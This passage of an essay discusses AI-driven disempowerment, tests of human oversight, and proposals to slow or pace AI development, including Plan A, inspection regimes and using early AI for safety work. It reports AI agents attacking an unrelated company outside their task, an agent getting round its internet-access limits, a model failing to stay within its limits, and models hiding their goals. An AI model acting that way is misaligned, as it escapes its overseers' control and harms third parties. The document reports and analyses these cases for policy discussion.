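Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, and others are trying to create a Gradual Disempowerment Index. The hardest part is defining what a group of people wants and working out what would have happened if they had wanted something else. Political scientists already struggle with this. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared opinion polls with the outcomes of 1,779 American policy questions and concluded that average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics replied that middle-income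 and rich Americans agree on most issues, so it is hard to tell whose wishes the government is following. An index would have the same problem, and AI would make it worse.

Tests of human oversight would be easier to interpret. American airport security projects fake images of weapons onto X-ray screens to check whether staff are paying attention. A government could insert deliberate mistakes into AI recommendations to benefits officers or judges. If benefits officers approved 90 out of 100 of these mistakes, people would not be in control of that office, even if a person signed every letter.

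From January 2027, California will require employers that announce mass layoffs caused largely by automation to list the jobs affected, the work they are automating and the technology they are using. The state will publish summaries of these reports. The summaries will leave out people whom firms never hired, but if public employers had to report too, they could show whether automation was reaching occupations that hold particular power, such as prison guards or election staff.

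Duvenaud is also working on better forecasts. He and colleagues are training language models only on text written before a certain date, such as 1930, and asking them to predict later headlines. If they find a method that works on the past, they could use it with today's models to estimate how a policy would affect people's influence. Keeping later information out of the training text is difficult, and the future may be less predictable than the past.

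### Rivals and incumbents

A country that kept people in charge could fall behind one that did not. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that the most powerful economies might then be the ones where people had least power. Researchers disagree about how strong this competitive pressure would be. At a conference that Duvenaud helped to organise, one speaker argued that competition between states limits how much they can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another participant replied with a model in which two rival powers reach a stable balance and both still spend a lot on welfare. Some safeguards would also weaken a country more than others. Requiring human approval for every military decision could lose it a war, whereas counting votes by hand hardly weakens it.

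Safeguards could also protect people and companies that are already powerful. Doctors and lawyers would benefit from rules that reserved work for them, while their patients and clients waited longer and paid more. A $5 million audit would be trivial for an AI company with $10 billion in revenue but would take half the revenue of one with $10 million. If the smaller company closed, control of AI would become more concentrated, which is what the audit was meant to prevent. Governments could reduce this risk by paying for the audits or auditing only the most powerful models, though a government that chose the auditors would gain some control over the companies.

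## Could AI development be slowed to make time for preparation?

Governments could probably slow AI development if the United States and China agreed to, because nearly all the computing power it needs is in large data centres that are hard to hide. Neither government has agreed. The best-known proposals aim mainly to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything, but most people could lose their jobs long before it arrived.

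### Stopping at the brink

*Is it time for a pause?*, a 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, argues that the most important time for developers to pause is just before they train a model powerful enough to make humans entirely obsolete. It argues that they should then take as long as they need to work on alignment, with help from their existing models. If they went ahead and the new model turned out to be misaligned, people might not be able to take back control.

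A pause at that point would also let people keep their leverage while they reformed taxes and passed laws to protect their political power, because firms and governments would still need human workers. The post does not discuss this advantage.

The post also argues for slowing down well before the brink. Researchers had speculated about alignment for decades, and GPT-4 gave them a model worth experimenting on, which made each extra year more useful. An earlier slowdown would also prepare developers and governments for the harder job of recognising the brink and making everyone stop there. Ideally, developers would make their models slightly bigger, test them, pause, and repeat. If each step allowed 1.5 times as much computing and was followed by six months of testing, a hundredfold increase would take 12 steps and six years, about twice as long as at the recent pace of four- to fivefold a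 year.

The post expressed much less confidence in an open letter of March 2023, in which signatories including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI was probably the only company that could have trained such a system in that time, so the pause would have let its competitors catch up. OpenAI might then have trained an even larger model to recover its lead. The post argued instead for compulsory outside audits before each dangerous training run, which would burden every developer.

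### What delay would cost

*The costs of caution*, another 2023 post on the blog, describes what people would lose by waiting. About 150,000 people die every day, nearly all from causes that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and AI could supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions. The author's grandparents were in their nineties, and faster AI might have been their best chance of living more than a few years longer. The author still wanted to slow AI development, because the world could not recover from the worst outcomes.

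The number of deaths gives a rough idea of how much a delay would have to reduce the risk from AI. About 150,000 people die each day, or 55 million a year, which is about 0.7% of everyone alive. Suppose AI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by about 7 points. On this reasoning, somebody who puts the total risk at 1% should reject even a two-year delay, but somebody who puts it at 30% might accept ten years.

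These figures overstate the harm of waiting. One reader of the post pointed out that scientists designed the COVID vaccine quickly, but testing, making and distributing it took much longer. Another noted that many people already die of curable diseases because they can't afford treatment. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths at first, a year's delay would need to lower the risk by just 0.07 points to be worthwhile.

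Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote Mechanize's optimistic forecast about life after work, opposes delay. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, he argues that nobody can predict the long-term effects of slowing AI down, so governments should not impose certain harm on people alive now for speculative benefits. This is a good reply to people who justify delay by its effects on distant generations, but it is weaker against the calculation above, which counts only people alive today. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also considers the interests of people alive today, and compares them to a patient with a worsening heart condition. Surgery might kill the patient immediately, but waiting becomes more dangerous every day. Waiting makes sense only if a better surgeon may become available.

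Delay is harder to justify as a way of protecting wages, because a government can send money to someone who has lost a job but can't compensate someone who died because a cure came five years late. The argument for delay is stronger if losing work would also mean permanently losing political power, which money would not make up for either.

### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The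 Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reasoned that no company or country can slow AI development alone.

Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposes three steps:

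- AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law might forbid such agreements.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

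He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He does not think this was true in 2023, when, in his view, studying alignment was like learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. *Is it time for a pause?* called the same period a golden age for alignment research. The disagreement matters less now, since both views suggest that research on today's models would be useful.

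In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require audits and embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence, which encourages its competitors to race too.

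Musk supported Amodei's first essay but expected research to continue at the same speed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would give workers in other industries more time, but only the few companies that built the most capable AI would have access to it.

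The most detailed proposal is Plan A, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in July. Their *AI 2040* presents it as a scenario of what should happen, rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the plan's four principles. Governments would forbid runaway acceleration of AI research. Companies would publish how they trained their models, and others would be free to catch up. If the agreement broke down, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since signing it.

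Kokotajlo and his colleagues think something like Plan A has a 5% to 20% chance of happening. If it did happen, he thinks the chance of total catastrophe would still be about 15%, but he considers every alternative worse.

### A slowdown that leaves 8% of people in work

Plan A's main pause comes too late to save most jobs. It begins in the mid-2030s, when AI already outperforms the best human experts. The economy then grows so fast that governments limit it to doubling once a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. About half of all Americans have one today, so roughly five out of six jobs would disappear in ten years, far more than the number of workers who would retire in that time.

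Kokotajlo would also prefer AI companies to automate everybody else's jobs before their own. That would be safer, because AI would take longer to speed up AI research, but it would bring forward job losses in other industries. Stopping all new development would not prevent those losses either. He expects that even if AI never improved beyond its 2026 level, people would take 20 years to make full use of it, and that doing so would change the world about as much as the internet did.

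Even if a slowdown succeeded, society would therefore still need to replace wages by the mid-2030s. In the scenario, a citizens' dividend replaces them, and rapid growth makes it cheap. After GDP had doubled three times, a basic income of $12,000 for every American adult would cost little more than 1% of GDP.

Political safeguards would be just as urgent. In the scenario, many companies in several countries have equally capable AI, and the public can see how they trained it, which would make it harder for one company to dominate. But more than nine out of ten people would have no job, so they could not strike if their government cut the dividend, as Alaska's did. Plan A would give governments more time to prevent this than an uncontrolled race would, but they would have to act before the main pause, while most people still had jobs.

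### Those who would stop and those who won't slow down

Others would keep AI from reaching that level. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI as AI that combines great autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that only this combination could replace people wholesale. He would set hard limits on the computing power that developers can use to train and run AI, and enforce them partly through security features in the chips. Anybody who built AI with all three properties would be liable for any harm it caused, even if they had been careful. Companies could still build what he calls Tool AI, such as a system that is very good at medical research but can't decide for itself what to do. The halt would be indefinite rather than permanent, because he accepts that humanity might later decide to go further.

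Tool AI could still replace many workers. Software doesn't need to be general to settle insurance claims, and Aguirre admits that such tools would be highly disruptive. But in Korinek and Suh's model, wages can keep rising if some tasks always need a person and machines don't take over the others too quickly. So this kind of halt might protect wages, which Plan A doesn't try to do.

The journalist Garrison Lovely used to recommend building a "pause button" like the one AI company employees asked for. In *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* (2026), he calls this wholly inadequate because, he says, the industry aims to replace everyone. He thinks most people would want to stop that project if companies had not convinced them it was inevitable. His post calls on people to organise but doesn't explain how to stop a country that wants to continue.

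The two governments that matter most, those of the US and China, have rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump responded to Amodei's first essay with "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to preserve American dominance. China has some reason to think so, since The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei also wants to restrict its access to advanced chips. The two countries have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't limit what either can build.

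### Could inspectors find a secret project?

According to 80,000 Hours, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Kokotajlo argues that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with projects run openly.

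This argument is convincing early in a pause but less so as the pause goes on. Suppose an open project uses a fifth of the world's AI computing to train a model in four months. A secret project with 1% would need almost seven years to do the same. But better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year. If this continued, after three years the secret project could train an equally good model in three months. Open projects would still be ahead if they were allowed to keep improving, but a pause would prevent that. Publishing all AI research would also let cheats copy the best methods. Governments would therefore have to slow research on algorithms too, or keep lowering the amount of computing that anyone could use without inspection.

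Inspectors would also have to work out what the declared chips were being used for. Kokotajlo suggests that a first American law might require companies to use 80% of their computing to serve customers and no more than 20% for research. But much AI research now consists of running agents, which looks much like serving a customer. A company could evade the limit by selling its agents' time to a friendly firm that did the research on its behalf. To catch this, inspectors would need to see customers' requests, but those are meant to stay private under Plan A.

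### Chips that pile up during a pause

If governments limited training but companies kept buying chips, the next model could be far more capable than the last when the limit ended. The computing used for training has recently grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a model trained after a two-year pause could use 16 to 25 times as much computing as the last one. Barnett made this objection in a 2023 online thread, which a reader of *Is it time for a pause?* summarised. He thought a government might lift the ban suddenly, for example to win a war. The longer the ban lasted, the more dangerous it would be to lift, so its supporters would keep extending it.

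Plan A proposes destroying the chips made since the agreement if the agreement fails, so that nobody gains from having waited. The United States and China could each hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where each could destroy the other's without killing anyone or starting a war.

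Obsolescence would make this threat harder to carry out. By the mid-2030s the new data centres would be running most of the economy, including hospitals and food supplies, and few people would still know how to do the work. A government that destroyed its rival's data centres might cause a famine, and it would expect the rival to destroy its own. Each side might therefore doubt that the other would carry out the threat, and cheating would look safer. The threat would be more believable in the first few years, or if both countries kept enough older computing power and skilled workers to run essential services.

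Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should start by regulating its own companies and then invite China to match it. He believes that Chinese developers mostly build on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China as well. The Plan A scenario is more pessimistic about the United States acting alone. According to Scott Alexander, who contributed to it, analysts in the story keep warning that China would continue its own research (*Introducing Plan A*). If Kokotajlo is right, an American slowdown of a year or two would be less risky than its opponents claim, but a longer one would give Chinese companies time to develop their own methods.

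### Recognising the model that should not be trained

Developers can stop just before building a dangerous model only if they know what a model will be able to do before they train it. They are already running out of tests that are hard enough for new models, and Cotra told Wiblin in October 2025 that even a perfect score on every existing benchmark would not convince her that a model threatened the world. A model could also hide its goals until it no longer needed to, which Kokotajlo considers one of the main reasons alignment will take years.

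Cotra wants companies to publish their highest internal test scores every three months, because a company might use a dangerous model for its own research long before releasing it. She would also track how much code AI both writes and reviews, which shows how far people have handed decisions to AI. The clearest sign would be a company making discoveries faster than before, but by then little time would be left. METR found such an acceleration at Anthropic in November 2026.

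These measures are designed to detect an intelligence explosion. They would be much worse at detecting economic obsolescence, because no single model would cause it. Wages could collapse years after developers trained the models responsible, once those models were cheap and thousands of firms had reorganised around them. Average pay would probably give little warning either.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic paused

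OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September one of OpenAI's agents got round the limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models and stopped testing them or letting them use tools. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given.

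These pauses show that companies can stop quickly without a law or treaty, even at some commercial cost. They are weaker evidence that companies could slow down for years. OpenAI released GPT-6 less than a week after restarting its largest run. Progress at Anthropic still sped up that year, and customers could keep replacing workers with the models they already had.

Security incidents, not job losses, prompted the pauses. When an AI agent breaks into another company, the incident has a date and the agent's developer is clearly responsible. Firms stop hiring young programmers gradually, so there is no such date, and every AI company can say that the others' products were equally to blame. Amodei mentions economic disruption as a risk of AI, but neither of his reasons for slowing down concerns it. A slowdown to protect workers would probably have to come from governments.

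### Using early AI to prepare

Cotra describes a different approach, which is to get more done in the time available. Once AI could do AI research, companies would move much of its labour from improving AI to protecting people from it. The AI systems would work on alignment, defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and adapting political institutions. All the leading companies have roughly this plan for making superintelligence safe. Cotra thinks it is less absurd than it sounds, because people have often used a technology against the problems it created, as the police did with cars after criminals got them.

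The plan assumes people could trust the AI's work before they had solved alignment, or could at least check it. Kokotajlo proposes having independently trained systems monitor one another. Some tasks are easier to check than others. An engineer can test whether a repair to a computer network stops an attack, but nobody can quickly test whether a new tax system would keep people fed for 30 years. AI will probably also improve at AI research sooner than at law or politics, so it might be least useful for social preparation when people need it most.

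The plan also assumes that people would notice when to switch and have enough time afterwards. Cotra thinks a year or less might pass between AI taking over AI research and the arrival of AI too powerful to control. With a million AI workers, a government could draft a tax reform and simulate its effects within days, but legislators would still have to agree on it, and voters would have to trust the result. Kokotajlo similarly argues that society can't change much faster than people can think, however fast their AI assistants are.

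Work that has to wait for people or for physical construction therefore needs to start early. This includes laws, treaties and payment systems. It also includes long trials, because AI can't find out in a month how people will feel after ten years without a job. AI could do more of the work that is mostly analysis, such as searching a draft law for loopholes.

Competition could defeat the plan even if the AI were trustworthy. According to Wiblin, no company had promised a specific share of its AI labour to this work as of October 2025. Suppose two equal companies reach this point at the same time, and one moves half of its AI labour to safety and social preparation. If that halved its speed, it would be six months behind after a year, just when progress was fastest. It would gain little in return, because a better unemployment insurance system benefits its competitors' customers as much as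 its own, so each company would prefer the other to do the work.

A law could require every company to set aside the same share of its AI labour, and the embedded evaluators that Amodei wants could check that they did. Companies might still describe ordinary product development as safety work, so the evaluators would need the power to reject such claims. For social preparation, governments could avoid this problem by paying for the AI labour themselves. They would need to sign contracts early, while companies still wanted to sell access to their best models, because a company might earn more during an intelligence explosion by keeping all of its AI researchers working on AI.
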